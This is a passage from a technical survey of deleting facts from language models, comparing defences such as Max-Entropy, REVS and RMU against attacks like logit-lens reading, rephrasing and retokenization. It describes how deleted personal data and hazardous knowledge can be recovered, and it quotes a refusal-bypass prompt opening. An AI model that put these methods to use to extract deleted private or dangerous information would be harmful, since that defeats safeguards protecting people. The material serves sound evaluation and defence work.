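| (1, 1) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.05 | 1.10 |

In the original state, the Head Projection loss is 0.867 − 0.117 + 0.05 = 0.80. Moving to (1, 3) reduces the loss to zero because "Spain" ranks last. But the entropy stays the same because the distribution is just as uneven, with "unknown" on top. Moving to (1, 1) gives the highest entropy possible with three tokens. With GPT-J's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a flat distribution would give "Spain" a probability of 0.002%, the same as every other token.

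The Max-Entropy formula has no term for the answer, so it penalizes everything the lens can read at those layers, including the fact that the answer is a country. This may be an advantage, because an attacker who reads a flat distribution doesn't get a list of countries to choose from.

Anyone implementing the Head Projection defence should exclude the answer when finding the $k$-th token. Otherwise, if the answer is in $k$-th place, the two probabilities in the formula cancel, and the search gets no signal to push the answer lower at that layer.

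### Which layers the objectives cover

Patil and colleagues applied the defences to the layers where their tuned attacks recovered the most answers. They also included all the later layers up to the output, so that the answer would not reappear after the last layer the attacker reads.

| Model | Layers in the model | Layers the Head Projection attack reads | Layers the defences cover |
|---|---|---|---|
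| GPT-J | 28 | 17–21 | 8–9 and 16–28 |
| GPT2-XL | 48 | 41–45 | 36–48 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 23–27 | 23–32 |

For GPT-J, the objective includes layers 8 and 9 because the Probability Delta attack reads them. It excludes layers 10 to 15, although an edit at layer 6 may still affect them.

The defences cover every layer that the Head Projection attack reads. This test favours the defences, since a real developer wouldn't know which layers an attacker would choose. A developer could cover every layer after the edit, but Patil and colleagues don't report how much more damage that would do.

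### Results against the attack they were built for

The table shows how often the Head Projection attack recovered the deleted answer with B = 20. Fact erasure, which only lowers the answer's probability at the output, is the comparison:

| Model and facts | Editing method | Fact erasure | Head Projection defence | Max-Entropy defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, CounterFact | ROME | 22.2% | 4.4% | 1.7% |
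| GPT-J, zsRE | ROME | 41.4% | 31.3% | 2.9% |
| Llama-2-7B, CounterFact | ROME | 15.9% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| GPT2-XL, CounterFact | ROME | 35.6% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | MEMIT | 39.2% | 19.4% | 34.2% |
| GPT-J, zsRE | MEMIT | 42.5% | 53.5% | 39.9% |
| GPT2-XL, CounterFact | MEMIT | 55.6% | 21.0% | 21.9% |

With ROME, the Max-Entropy defence works well on all three models. On GPT-J, the attack recovered 10 of the 587 CounterFact answers, compared with 130 after fact erasure. Guessing twenty plausible answers would probably recover far more than 10, so the attacker's lists can't contain many plausible answers of the right kind.

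The Head Projection defence is less reliable. On zsRE it let the attack recover 142 of 454 answers (31.3%), which is worse than the 20.7% for simply inserting a false answer. The two defences had almost identical Rewrite Scores on zsRE (90.5% and 90.7%), so a weaker edit doesn't explain the gap between them.

With ROME, the Head Projection and Max-Entropy defences reduced accuracy on neighbouring facts little more than fact erasure did, and on GPT-J they reduced it less. Accuracy on GPT-J fell by 6.4 points with Head Projection and 6.3 with Max-Entropy, compared with 8.7 with fact erasure. On GPT2-XL, it fell by 3.1 points with all three objectives. On Llama-2-7B, it fell by 16.8 points with Head Projection and 17.1 with Max-Entropy, compared with 16.2 with fact erasure. A developer probably can't use a method that lowers accuracy on related facts by about 17 points for each deletion.

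The two failed fine-tuning runs that gave a baseline for the attacks used these layered objectives. Their Rewrite Scores of 0.17% and 0.00% show that no edit took place, so we can't judge either objective as a defence from the attack's 99% success rate. Constrained fine-tuning did work with fact erasure, so its settings may have been unsuitable for the layered losses.

Later work has not settled which of the two objectives is better. *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs* tested both on LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model that takes images and text, and found that the Head Projection defence was the most effective overall. The edits applied LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices, to the MLP in one layer.

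Among newer methods, TULIP targets a single layer for each input but protects the hidden states for other material at every layer. PARS, from *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, defends against trained probes.

### Does it help to change more layers' weights?

The results for MEMIT don't support changing many layers' weights in order to delete an answer from many layers' hidden states. In every comparison in the table, the attack recovered more answers after MEMIT than after the corresponding ROME edit. The layered objectives helped in some cases. The Head Projection defence halved the attack's success on CounterFact, and both defences reduced it by more than half on GPT2-XL. On zsRE, however, Max-Entropy improved on fact erasure by less than three points, and the Head Projection defence did worse than fact erasure.

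MEMIT's edits may have been weaker, as Patil and colleagues caution. The GPT-J results fit this explanation, since Max-Entropy with MEMIT lowered the score on neighbouring facts by 3.3 points, about half as much as with ROME. A stronger MEMIT edit might have hidden the answer better but also done more damage.

The comparison is fairer on GPT2-XL, where ROME and MEMIT with the Max-Entropy defence had nearly the same Rewrite Score (97.3% and 97.6%) and did the same damage to neighbouring facts (3.1 points). The attack recovered 21.9% of the answers after MEMIT but 6.3% after ROME, so edit strength is unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, MEMIT did less damage to random facts (0.7 points, compared with 1.2).

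Another possible reason is that MEMIT, unlike ROME, reaches the new value only approximately. An approximate value may be close enough to change the model's final answer but not to keep the original answer out of the top four tokens at five layers. Nobody appears to have tested this directly. One test would be to run the same search with ROME and apply only part of the resulting change.

For deleting one fact, the evidence favours ROME with the Max-Entropy objective over MEMIT with either layered objective. There is less evidence about deleting many facts at once, which MEMIT was designed to do.

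### REVS: lowering a token's rank in selected neurons

*REVS* (Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, 2024) checks each layer separately and, without using gradients, edits only the layers that promote the unwanted token, whereas MEMIT searches for one target and divides the change needed to reach it among the layers.

Let $E$ be the model's output matrix. For one prompt and one token to delete, REVS does the following at each layer:

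1. It multiplies the MLP layer's output by $E$ and finds the token's rank. If the token already ranks low enough, REVS skips the layer. In GPT-J the target was a rank of around 2,600.
2. It finds the neurons that respond most strongly to the prompt (100 in GPT-J). Among these, it picks the one whose column of $W_{\text{out}}$ most favours the token.
3. It multiplies that column by $E$ to get a score for every token, replaces the unwanted token's score with a low one, and converts the scores back into a column. It repeats this until the token ranks about 37,500th out of 50,400 in that column.
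4. It checks the token's rank in the layer's output again. If the token still ranks too high, REVS moves on to another neuron, up to a limit of 30 per layer in GPT-J.

The conversion in step 3 uses the pseudoinverse of $E$, which finds the column whose scores come closest to the requested ones. If $n$ is the original column, $w$ is the token's row in $E$ and $\delta$ is the requested change in its score, the new column is

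$$n^* = n + \delta\,(E^TE)^{-1}w$$

Here $(E^TE)^{-1}$ steers the change away from directions that would alter many other tokens' scores, much as $C^{-1}$ in ROME's update does for directions that ordinary text uses heavily.

In the toy model, suppose a neuron's column is (2, 0), which gives scores of 4 for "Spain", 2 for "Italy" and 0 for "unknown". We ask for a score of −4 for "Spain", so $\delta = -8$. The formula changes the column to (−1.33, 0.67), which gives scores of −2.67, −0.67 and 1.33. "Spain" is now last, but its score isn't as low as we asked, because two numbers can't produce every combination of three scores. "Italy" has fallen too, because its row overlaps with the row for "Spain".

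The problem is much greater in a real model. In GPT-J, a column of 4,096 numbers determines 50,400 scores. Averaged over the vocabulary, one pass achieves only about 8% of the requested change (4,096 divided by 50,400), so REVS has to repeat the step.

The overall score depended heavily on how the neurons were chosen. On GPT-J, choosing them at random scored zero, choosing them only by how much they promote the token scored 22, and choosing them only by how strongly they activate on the prompt scored 69. Combining the two criteria scored 75. A neuron that would promote the token but does not activate on the prompt contributes nothing to the leak. Setting the chosen neurons to zero instead of editing them worked badly. With five neurons zeroed, the model could no longer reproduce any of the other addresses it had memorized.

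### Testing REVS on real addresses

Ashuach and colleagues wanted to test deletion on information that models had memorized. They searched 15,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of training text, and found 205 email addresses and 203 web addresses that Llama-3-8B could reproduce exactly. GPT-J could reproduce 288 email addresses. The passages also contained 357 phone numbers, but Llama-3-8B had memorized none of them, so to test the deletion of numbers, the researchers fine-tuned the models on sentences containing invented US social security numbers.

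An email address usually takes several tokens. The researchers deleted only the two rarest tokens in each address, assuming that an attacker needs the complete sequence. For "lewis.david@email.com", those would be "wis" and "avid". They deleted either 50 addresses or half of the social security numbers at once, then tested the model.

Their lens test is stricter than that of Patil and colleagues. It reads every layer, looks at the 100 highest-ranked and 100 lowest-ranked tokens, and uses the layer that reveals the most. A "hidden" score of 100 means that for every sequence at least one of the two tokens stayed off these lists at every layer. "Kept" is the percentage of the other memorized sequences that the model can still reproduce. For comparison, the researchers also ran MEMIT with an objective that lowers the token's probability, both layered defences, and RMU:

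| Method | Llama-3-8B emails: hidden | Kept | Llama-3-8B numbers: hidden | Kept | GPT-J emails: hidden | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 63.6 | 24.8 | 30.7 | 22.7 | 79.6 | 58.1 |
| Head Projection defence | 64.3 | 20.4 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 82.6 | 75.6 |
| Max-Entropy defence | 69.8 | 20.2 | 5.2 | 1.4 | 35.0 | 57.9 |
| RMU | 15.1 | 32.6 | 13.5 | 38.7 | 15.9 | 44.8 |
| REVS | 59.7 | 65.7 | 98.9 | 82.2 | 81.1 | 69.0 |

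On Llama's email addresses, the layered defences hid slightly more than REVS, but the model lost about 80% of the other addresses it had memorized. On the social security numbers, REVS did far better than the layered defences, which hid almost nothing and made the model lose nearly everything else it had memorized. On GPT-J's email addresses, the Head Projection defence was about as good as REVS and much better than Max-Entropy, although Max-Entropy did better than Head Projection in most of the single-fact tests.

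These failures may come from deleting many sequences at once rather than from the layered objectives. The researchers applied both defences through edits to several layers (3 to 5 in Llama and 3 to 8 in GPT-J), and MEMIT had similar trouble on Llama. They also tuned every method to maximize a combined score of their own. Even so, a defence that works when deleting one fact may not work when deleting fifty.

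Most of this damage would not show up in scores on a general exam such as MMLU. On Llama, no method changed the MMLU score by more than half a point, even when the model had lost nearly all the other social security numbers. Deleting the numbers with REVS did lower accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 47.8% to 44.2%, possibly because its edits affected number tokens.

REVS also damages similar information. When the researchers targeted 50 email addresses for deletion, a third of the others disappeared too. For web addresses, REVS scored 78.2 for hiding the targets but only 30.9 for keeping the others. Stronger edits hid the targeted email addresses completely but also lost more of the others.

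Ashuach and colleagues also tried inserting random characters into the prompts before reading the layers. On Llama's email addresses, the score for this attack rose from 36.6 in the unedited model to 71.5 after REVS. Their version of the Probability Delta attack is less informative because it hardly worked even before deletion, with a score already above 90 on the unedited Llama.

Deleting two tokens may not be enough to protect an address. If the prompt is "Contact David Lewis at", an attacker who recovers everything except "wis" can fill in the gap from the name. The edited model also tended to replace a deleted address with another plausible one, which could belong to a real person. Before relying on REVS to delete personal data, a developer should check how much of each address someone could reconstruct from the remaining tokens and the context.

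### RMU: pushing hidden states toward a random vector

All the methods so far require someone to specify the answer to remove. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wanted to remove whole areas of hazardous knowledge, for which nobody has a complete list of questions and answers. Their benchmark, WMDP, measures this knowledge with multiple-choice questions on topics related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Their method, RMU, requires only a collection of text on the unwanted topic.

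RMU trains the model to produce meaningless hidden states on that text. Before training, the developer draws a random direction $u$ of length 1 and keeps it fixed. Let $h_t$ be the original model's hidden state for token $t$ at a chosen layer, and $h'_t$ the hidden state of the model in training. The loss is

$$\frac{1}{T_f}\sum_{t \in \text{forget}} \lVert h'_t - c\,u\rVert^2 \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{T_r}\sum_{t \in \text{retain}} \lVert h'_t - h_t\rVert^2$$

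where $T_f$ and $T_r$ are the numbers of tokens in the unwanted text and in the text to retain. The first term pulls hidden states on unwanted text toward the same large vector $c\,u$, and the second keeps other hidden states where they were. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance.

The objective applies to the hidden state of one layer, and training changes MLP weights in that layer and the two before it. Li and colleagues chose layer 7 for Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, and layer 15 for the larger Yi-34B. Later layers receive the altered hidden state through the residual stream, so a change at one layer can disrupt all of them. They used Wikipedia for the text to retain because text closer to the unwanted topic could teach the model what it was supposed to forget.

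On Yi-34B, RMU reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 75.3% to 30.7% and on the cybersecurity questions from 49.7% to 29.0%, where random guessing gives 25%. Overall accuracy on MMLU fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%, with the losses concentrated in related subjects. RMU removed ordinary virology knowledge along with the hazardous kind, reducing accuracy on MMLU's virology questions from 57.2% to 22.3%. Accuracy on college biology fell less, from 88.9% to 84.0%.

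An earlier version of the method pushed hidden states in a meaningful direction, found by comparing prompts such as "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism". Li and colleagues then discovered that a random direction worked just as well, because the method worked by increasing the size of the hidden states.

This suggests that RMU may be hiding the knowledge, and later analysis of RMU models has partly confirmed it. On hazardous prompts, the model adds a large vector in a nearly constant direction to the residual stream, which overwhelms the other information and makes the model produce gibberish. Removing the component in that direction makes the model coherent again and restores a substantial part of its hazardous knowledge without any retraining. Some of the knowledge stays inaccessible, so RMU does more than add noise. Its training may also redirect neurons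 that used to contribute to the correct answers.

Swamping may also explain why the lens can miss hazardous knowledge in models altered this way. Likewise, a flat distribution under the lens after editing with ROME and the Max-Entropy defence doesn't prove that the information is gone.

### Where RMU works, and for what

The choice of layer strongly affects RMU. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that steering hidden states toward a random vector works by making the model less confident about its next token. They found RMU less effective in middle and later layers. A likely reason is that hidden states tend to get longer as they pass through a model, so a fixed $c$ that is large relative to an early hidden state may be too small for a later one. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, replaces $c$ with a multiple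 of the original hidden state's length, $\beta\lVert h_t\rVert$, and works at most layers.

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) reports that models altered by RMU and similar methods may also misbehave when an ordinary question contains a single token from the forget set. Newer methods have outperformed RMU on its own benchmark. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes one called UUE, which left Llama-3-8B and Yi-34B less accurate than RMU did on the hazardous questions and slightly more accurate on MMLU. Multiple-choice accuracy can't show whether UUE removes the knowledge more deeply than RMU does.

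RMU has a weaker record on individual facts. When Ashuach and colleagues adapted it to target single tokens, it was the least effective of the methods they tried at hiding Llama's email addresses. Dosajh and Sanghi (2025), in *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, had more success with Adaptive RMU, which came fourth in a competition to unlearn invented biographies, stories and real documents. They tried every set of three consecutive layers in the 16-layer OLMo-1B and concluded that later layers are better for removing facts such as phone numbers.

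Their scores give only limited support for that conclusion. Layers 12 to 14 (counting from 0) had the best overall score (0.554), but layers 5 to 7 did better on the part that measured forgetting and retention directly (0.637, compared with 0.565). The later layers scored higher overall because of a test of whether an attacker could tell which documents the model had been trained on. The overall score also included MMLU, but the small model performed at about the level of chance on it whichever layers Dosajh and Sanghi edited, so MMLU could not reveal much damage. None of these scores measures what an attacker could read from the layers before the edit, and an edit that starts at layer 12 leaves the hidden states at layers 0 to 11 unchanged.

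## Testing with attacks the deletion was not designed for

Patil and colleagues designed the Max-Entropy defence to stop the Head Projection attack, which recovered only 1.7% of the deleted CounterFact answers when the defence was used with ROME on GPT-J. Because a real attacker can choose a different attack, the researchers also ran Probability Delta, which looks for tokens whose probability jumps between layers, and Input Rephrasing, which asks the question in other words. They call an attack "unforeseen" if the defence was not specifically designed to stop it. In this test, the Max-Entropy defence worked well against Probability Delta, but neither layered defence stopped Input Rephrasing.

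### Looking for sudden rises

The table shows how often Probability Delta recovered the deleted answer with B = 20:

| Model and facts | Editing method | Fact erasure | Head Projection defence | Max-Entropy defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, CounterFact | ROME | 25.4% | 20.3% | 2.4% |
| GPT-J, zsRE | ROME | 43.8% | 56.8% | 2.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, CounterFact | ROME | 26.0% | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| GPT2-XL, CounterFact | ROME | 40.9% | 41.4% | 41.4% |
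| GPT-J, CounterFact | MEMIT | 46.2% | 38.3% | 39.0% |
| GPT-J, zsRE | MEMIT | 42.1% | 72.5% | 38.1% |
| GPT2-XL, CounterFact | MEMIT | 41.7% | 41.3% | 61.3% |

On GPT-J with ROME, the Head Projection defence did poorly. The Probability Delta attack recovered 119 of the 587 CounterFact answers, compared with 26 for the attack the defence was built to stop. On zsRE, the defence left more answers exposed than fact erasure, which takes no account of the middle layers.

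The Probability Delta attack can succeed because a token can stay out of the top $k$ at every layer and still rise sharply between two of them. In the earlier example about the university in Madrid, "Spain" had a probability of 1% at layer 18 and 6% at layer 19, while the fourth most likely token had 8% at both. With $k = 4$ and a margin of one percentage point, the Head Projection loss is zero at both layers, so the search changes nothing. But "Spain" rises by five points, more than any other token, so Probability Delta ranks it first.

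The Max-Entropy defence leaves smaller changes for the attack to detect. If no token has a probability above 0.01% at either layer, none can rise by more than 0.01 percentage points, and small irregularities may decide which rises most. The defence can still fail, because the attack ranks tokens by how much their probabilities rise, however small the rises are. An answer that goes from 0.002% to 0.004% will still rank first if every other token rises by less.

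The Max-Entropy defence doesn't always work, as the results for GPT2-XL show. With ROME, both defences reduced the Head Projection attack's success to 6.3%, but Probability Delta still recovered 41.4% of the answers, slightly more than it did after fact erasure. The two defences have identical results, to two decimal places, for both whitebox attacks. Either the two searches produced almost the same edit, or the published table repeats one set of figures by mistake. With MEMIT, Probability Delta recovered at least 38% of the answers from each model, whichever layered defence the researchers used.

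### How unforeseen was this attack?

Probability Delta was new to the defences in only one respect, which is how it picks candidates. It uses the same logit lens as the Head Projection attack and the same prompt. It also reads mostly the same layers that the defences cover:

| Model | Layers Probability Delta reads | Layers the defences cover |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 8–9 and 16–23 | 8–9 and 16–28 |
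| GPT2-XL | 36–45 | 36–48 |
| Llama-2-7B | 21–30 | 23–32 |

On GPT-J, the defences cover every layer this attack reads. The 2.4% result therefore shows that the Max-Entropy defence can withstand a new way of ranking tokens at layers it already protects. It doesn't show what an attacker would find at layers 10 to 15, which the defence leaves out. Llama-2 is a slightly harder test because the attack also reads layers 21 and 22, and both defences still kept its success rate below 5%.

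The attacker was also less flexible than a real one would be. Patil and colleagues report one set of layers per model for each whitebox attack and don't describe retuning the attacks against the defended models, though the best settings could well differ after a defence. For example, the tuned attack on GPT-J ignores falling probabilities, but if "Spain" is still likely at layer 15 and the defence suppresses it at layer 16, the sharp fall could reveal it. The 2.4% is therefore best read as the success rate of an attacker who doesn't know which defence the developer used.

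### Asking the question another way

Input Rephrasing is a more independent test, because the layered defences do nothing specific to prevent it. Its success rates look quite different:

| Model and facts | Editing method | Fact erasure | Head Projection defence | Max-Entropy defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, CounterFact | ROME | 22.8% | 27.8% | 27.9% |
| GPT-J, zsRE | ROME | 15.6% | 18.5% | 18.5% |
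| Llama-2-7B, CounterFact | ROME | 51.4% | 55.1% | 52.9% |
| GPT2-XL, CounterFact | ROME | 6.1% | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | MEMIT | 34.1% | 42.8% | 50.8% |
| GPT-J, zsRE | MEMIT | 22.2% | 28.2% | 29.7% |
| GPT2-XL, CounterFact | MEMIT | 17.7% | 18.0% | 18.1% |

In 12 of the 14 comparisons, the attack succeeded more often against a layered defence than against fact erasure. Some of the differences are tiny, but there is no sign that clearing the answer from the middle layers for one prompt protects it when someone rewords the question. The low rates on GPT2-XL may be partly because the researchers gave this attack ten guesses instead of twenty in at least one experiment on that model.

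According to the introduction to the 2023 study, the defence lowers the success of whitebox attacks from 38% to 2.4%. But anyone who has the weights can also rephrase the question, and this attack succeeds 27.9% of the time on CounterFact against the edited GPT-J. The success rate for someone who downloads that model is therefore at least 27.9%. Some of those successes may be lucky guesses, as with the other attacks, but rephrasing recovered only 76% of the answers when practically nothing had been deleted, and it still recovered more than a third of that number from the defended model.

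The way ROME works suggests a reason. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so if two prompts are the same up to the end of the subject's name, the edited layer adds the same new value to both. The rest of the prompt determines what later layers extract from that value. The search may have found a value that hides "Spain" when the prompt continues "is in", but not when it continues "is located in the country of".

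Ashuach and colleagues found a similar weakness with their random-character attack, using a score where 100 means the attack found nothing. On the web addresses that Llama-3-8B had memorized, the score was 36.0 before deletion, 33.6 with the Head Projection defence and 39.5 with Max-Entropy, so these two defences gave practically no protection. REVS scored 79.8. The researchers reused the settings they had tuned on email addresses, which makes this dataset a fairer test of how well each method works on new data.

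### Training on paraphrases

To defend against paraphrased prompts, Patil and colleagues tested Input Rephrasing, which lowers the answer's probability on both the original prompt and five generated paraphrases of it. They used the same paraphrasing model as the attack, which should have favoured the defence.

With ROME and MEMIT, the defence that includes paraphrases in the edit never did better than fact erasure alone. On GPT-J with ROME, adding the paraphrases raised the rephrasing attack's success from 22.8% to 29.3% on CounterFact and from 15.6% to 29.1% on zsRE. On Llama-2, success rose from 51.4% to 70.1%. The defence worked when the attacker used the same paraphrases as the edit, but failed when the wording differed at all. It also made the deleted answers easier to recover from the middle layers, where the Head Projection attack recovered 84.8% of the zsRE answers, compared with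 41.4% after fact erasure.

Weaker edits explain some of this. A single new value now has to work for six prompts, and the Rewrite Score fell to 80.6% on zsRE and 68.2% on Llama-2. But the defence also failed on CounterFact with GPT-J, where the score was still 98.9%.

Making the edits more aggressive reduced the attack's success but lowered accuracy by 4.7 points on random facts and 27.8 points on neighbouring ones. With constrained fine-tuning, training on paraphrases did cut the rephrasing attack's success on GPT-J from 29.1% to 13.1%, but accuracy on neighbouring facts fell by about 27 points with or without the paraphrases. Losing that much accuracy for each deleted fact would make either approach useless in practice.

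### Questions about pictures

*Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs* extends these tests to models that take images, where an attacker can change the picture as well as the question. Its dataset, UnLOK-VQA, has 500 questions about pictures, each with a one-token answer. For every question, the researchers prepared three kinds of rewording:

- a neutral opening, such as "The following is a blogpost"
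- a paraphrase written by a language model
- an opening meant to get around a refusal, such as "You're an AI with access to vast knowledge about" the topic

They also altered each picture in three ways, by adding noise, by repainting an irrelevant object, or by generating a new picture from a description of the old one. The combined attack uses the hardest rewording with the hardest picture. These are the success rates against LLaVA-v1.5-7B with B = 20:

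| Objective | Head Projection | Probability Delta | New picture | Reworded question | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact erasure | 30.0% | 29.6% | 32.0% | 39.0% | 45.5% |
| Fact erasure with reworded questions | 15.9% | 19.5% | 20.3% | 23.7% | 32.2% |
| Max-Entropy defence | 18.5% | 18.1% | 30.4% | 40.2% | 43.1% |
| Head Projection defence | 3.6% | 13.3% | 5.8% | 10.1% | 15.7% |

The Head Projection defence was the best here, but it did much worse against attacks it wasn't built for. The Probability Delta attack recovered almost four times as many answers as the Head Projection attack, and the combined attack recovered more than four times as many. A further attack, which uses how the change between layers itself changes, did no better than Probability Delta (10.5%).

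The ranking of the two layered defences is the reverse of their ranking on GPT-J. The Max-Entropy edits had a Rewrite Score of 88%, compared with 99.9% for Head Projection, so they may have been weaker. Still, results from one model aren't enough for a developer to choose between the two defences.

Training on reworded questions helped more than it had in 2023. The researchers trained only on questions with a neutral opening, then tested all three kinds of rewording. Adding this training to fact erasure cut the attack's success rate from 35% to 11% with neutral openings, from 37% to 19% with model-written paraphrases, and from 46% to 26% with the hardest kind. (Their main comparison gives slightly lower rates for the hardest kind.) The training also protected against wordings it had not covered, but less well. Training on altered pictures helped only when the attacker's pictures came from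 the same distribution as the training pictures.

With the Head Projection defence, the combined attack succeeded 15.7% of the time when the researchers edited an MLP in the language model, but 57.3% of the time when they edited the projector, which passes information from the image encoder to the language model. With fact erasure as the objective, a 13-billion-weight version of LLaVA resisted both attacks they tried better than the 7-billion-weight version did. Two sizes and one objective aren't enough to establish that larger models are generally easier to protect.

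It is unclear how many of these successes involve stored knowledge. For example, the answer to a question about what kind of habitat a picture shows is "forest", which a model can get from the picture without remembering a deleted fact. The comparison between defences is still informative, but the absolute rates may be a poor guide to how well the deletion of someone's address would hold.

### Questions from an independent source

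A developer who writes both the deletion method and the test questions may unintentionally fit the method to those questions. Khan, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models*.

GraphSU is a method for forgetting facts that appear in several training examples. Suppose a company wants a model to forget what it plans to pay for another firm. Removing the sentence that states the price may not be enough if another sentence gives the same figure as the company's largest investment of the year. GraphSU links training examples that share names, relations or values, have similar meanings, or push the model's final-layer states in similar directions during training. It then spreads a score from the examples to forget through these links, and applies weaker forgetting pressure to the highest-scoring neighbours.

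The researchers compared GraphSU with a "seed-only" version, which uses the same training objective but leaves the neighbours alone. On GPT-2 Medium, they deleted 184 answers about TOFU's fictitious authors and tested the deletions with questions from their own templates. An answer counted as a leak if its similarity to the deleted one was at least 0.85. GraphSU reduced leaks from 93.3% to 46.8%.

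They then froze the models and detection thresholds, and had a separate language model write four new questions for each answer. That model was given only the original question and answer, and none of its questions exactly matched the templates. A combined detector counted a leak if any of several checks found one, including a search for the deleted phrase and a test of whether the new answer implied the old one.

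| Questions | Detector | Seed-only | GraphSU | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own templates | Original similarity score | 93.3% | 46.8% | 46.4 |
| 736 new questions | Original similarity score | 96.2% | 93.5% | 2.7 |
| 736 new questions | Combined | 75.7% | 62.1% | 13.6 |
| 342 new questions that worked before unlearning | Combined | 79.8% | 65.5% | 14.3 |

With the same detector, GraphSU's advantage shrank from 46 points to less than 3. The smaller figure may be too low. The similarity score flagged nearly every answer to the new questions, perhaps because any fluent sentence about the right author resembles the deleted one. The combined detector gives a more believable difference of about 14 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 9 to 18 for the full set of questions. GraphSU seems to help, but much less than the original test suggested, and around 60% of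 the new questions still produced a leak.

The templates probably made the method look better than it is, because both the templates and the graph used the same extracted facts about each author, along with alternative names. Khan and colleagues trained each model only once, so the confidence interval doesn't cover the variation between training runs.

Other recent tests vary the questions more systematically. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) used 25 types of paraphrase to turn TOFU's 4,000 questions into nearly 53,000, then translated them into 40 languages. One type left the question unchanged, as a control. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) used paraphrases from three language models for testing and from a fourth for training. Some of the test paraphrases drew out answers that the original questions no longer did.

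### Average or worst case

With many paraphrases per fact, the tester has to decide how to combine the results. Suppose a model reveals an address in reply to one of nine paraphrases. Its average leak rate is 11%, but anyone who tries all nine will get the address. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) therefore scores each forgotten fact by the most revealing paraphrase. For facts the model should keep, it uses the average, because a paraphrase can change which answers are acceptable.

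Small leak rates add up quickly. If each attempt has probability $p$ of revealing the answer and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p$ = 5% and $n$ = 20, this is 64%. Real attempts on the same fact aren't independent, so the true figure will usually be lower, but it can still be far above 5%.

The worst-case score also rises with more attempts for a model that is only guessing, so the tester should fix the number of attempts in advance and compare the result with the score guessing would get in the same number of attempts.

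### How to run the test

These results suggest a procedure that a developer could follow before claiming to have deleted something:

1. Set some attacks aside before designing the deletion. They should differ from the development attacks in more than their settings, for example by using different prompts or a different way of reading the hidden states. Ideally, somebody who doesn't know the method should write the questions.
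2. Run each reserved attack on the unedited model. If it can't recover the answers there, its failure after the deletion means nothing. The version of Probability Delta that Ashuach and colleagues used had this problem. Khan and colleagues avoided it in their smaller set of questions by keeping only those that had worked before unlearning.
3. Freeze the edited weights, the attack budget and the rule for counting a success. Then run the reserved attacks once, on facts that played no part in tuning.
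4. Report every attack separately, and also the share of facts that at least one attack recovered. Three attacks with twenty guesses each amount to a budget of up to sixty, so the guesser in the comparison should get sixty guesses too.
5. Let the attacker adapt to the defence, and test again on new facts.

Testing more facts puts a tighter limit on an attack's true success rate. If an attack recovers none of 100 answers, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. If it recovers none of 587, the limit is about 0.5%.

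An attacker can realistically adapt to a defence by practising on facts they already know. They can download the edited model, guess which published method the developer used, and delete other facts from it in the same way. Since they know those answers, they can find which layers and attack settings recover them best, then use the same ones on the fact they want. ROME takes only seconds per fact, so a hundred practice deletions are practical. Against the Max-Entropy defence on GPT-J, such an attacker might start with layers 10 to 15 and look for tokens whose probabilities fall.

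Research on image classifiers suggests that this step can change the result considerably. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examines defences against attacks that reconstruct training images. Attacks with simple changes to suit each defence recovered substantially more private information than the standard attacks. The study also recommends judging the reconstructed images with more than one classifier, for much the same reason that Khan and colleagues used several detectors.

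An adapted attack may also have to get around obstacles unrelated to deletion. GCG, the automated method for finding prompts that break a model's safeguards, uses gradients to choose its words. *Beyond Forgetting* points out that methods like RMU, which distort hidden states, can make those gradients uninformative. GCG might then fail even though the knowledge is still in the model, so a tester should also try attacks that don't need gradients.

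If the developer changes the method to stop an adapted attack, the method is then designed for that attack, so the next test needs a new attack.

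## Recovering facts by retokenizing the prompt or undoing part of the edit

An attacker who has the weights can try to recover a fact without rewording the question, either by splitting the same text into different tokens or by changing the edited weights. Studies from 2025 and 2026 tried both approaches, mostly against edits that replace one answer with another.

### The same prompt in different tokens

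A tokenizer always splits a given text in the same way, but its vocabulary usually allows many other splits. Llama 3's tokenizer turns "The novel 1984 was written by" into eight tokens, including " novel" and " written". The same text can be entered as "T", "h", "e", " ", "n", "ove", "l" and so on. Models see only the standard split in training, but they understand many of the others. A company that offers a model through a website splits the text itself, whereas anyone who has downloaded the weights can enter whatever tokens they like.

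In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser and colleagues used this on edited models. They edited Llama-3-8B with AlphaEdit to give George R.R. Martin as the author of *1984*. The edited model's output was Martin with the standard split, George Orwell with the split above, and Michael Moorcock with a third split, so an unusual split can also produce an unrelated wrong answer.

This may be because ROME and its successors add a correction when the subject's key appears, and they compute that key from the standard tokens. A different split produces a somewhat different key. Suppose that in the toy example of ROME, an unusual split changes the Alhambra's key from (1, 1) to (1, 0.1). The size of the correction depends on the product of the key with $C^{-1}k_*$, which was (0.25, 1). This product falls from 1.25 to 0.35, so the layer applies only 28% of the correction. It returns (1.54, 1.22), which scores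 3.08 for "Spain" and 2.44 for "unknown", so the deleted answer scores highest again. This explanation is plausible, but Baser and colleagues didn't test it, and they don't commit to any account of where a model stores facts.

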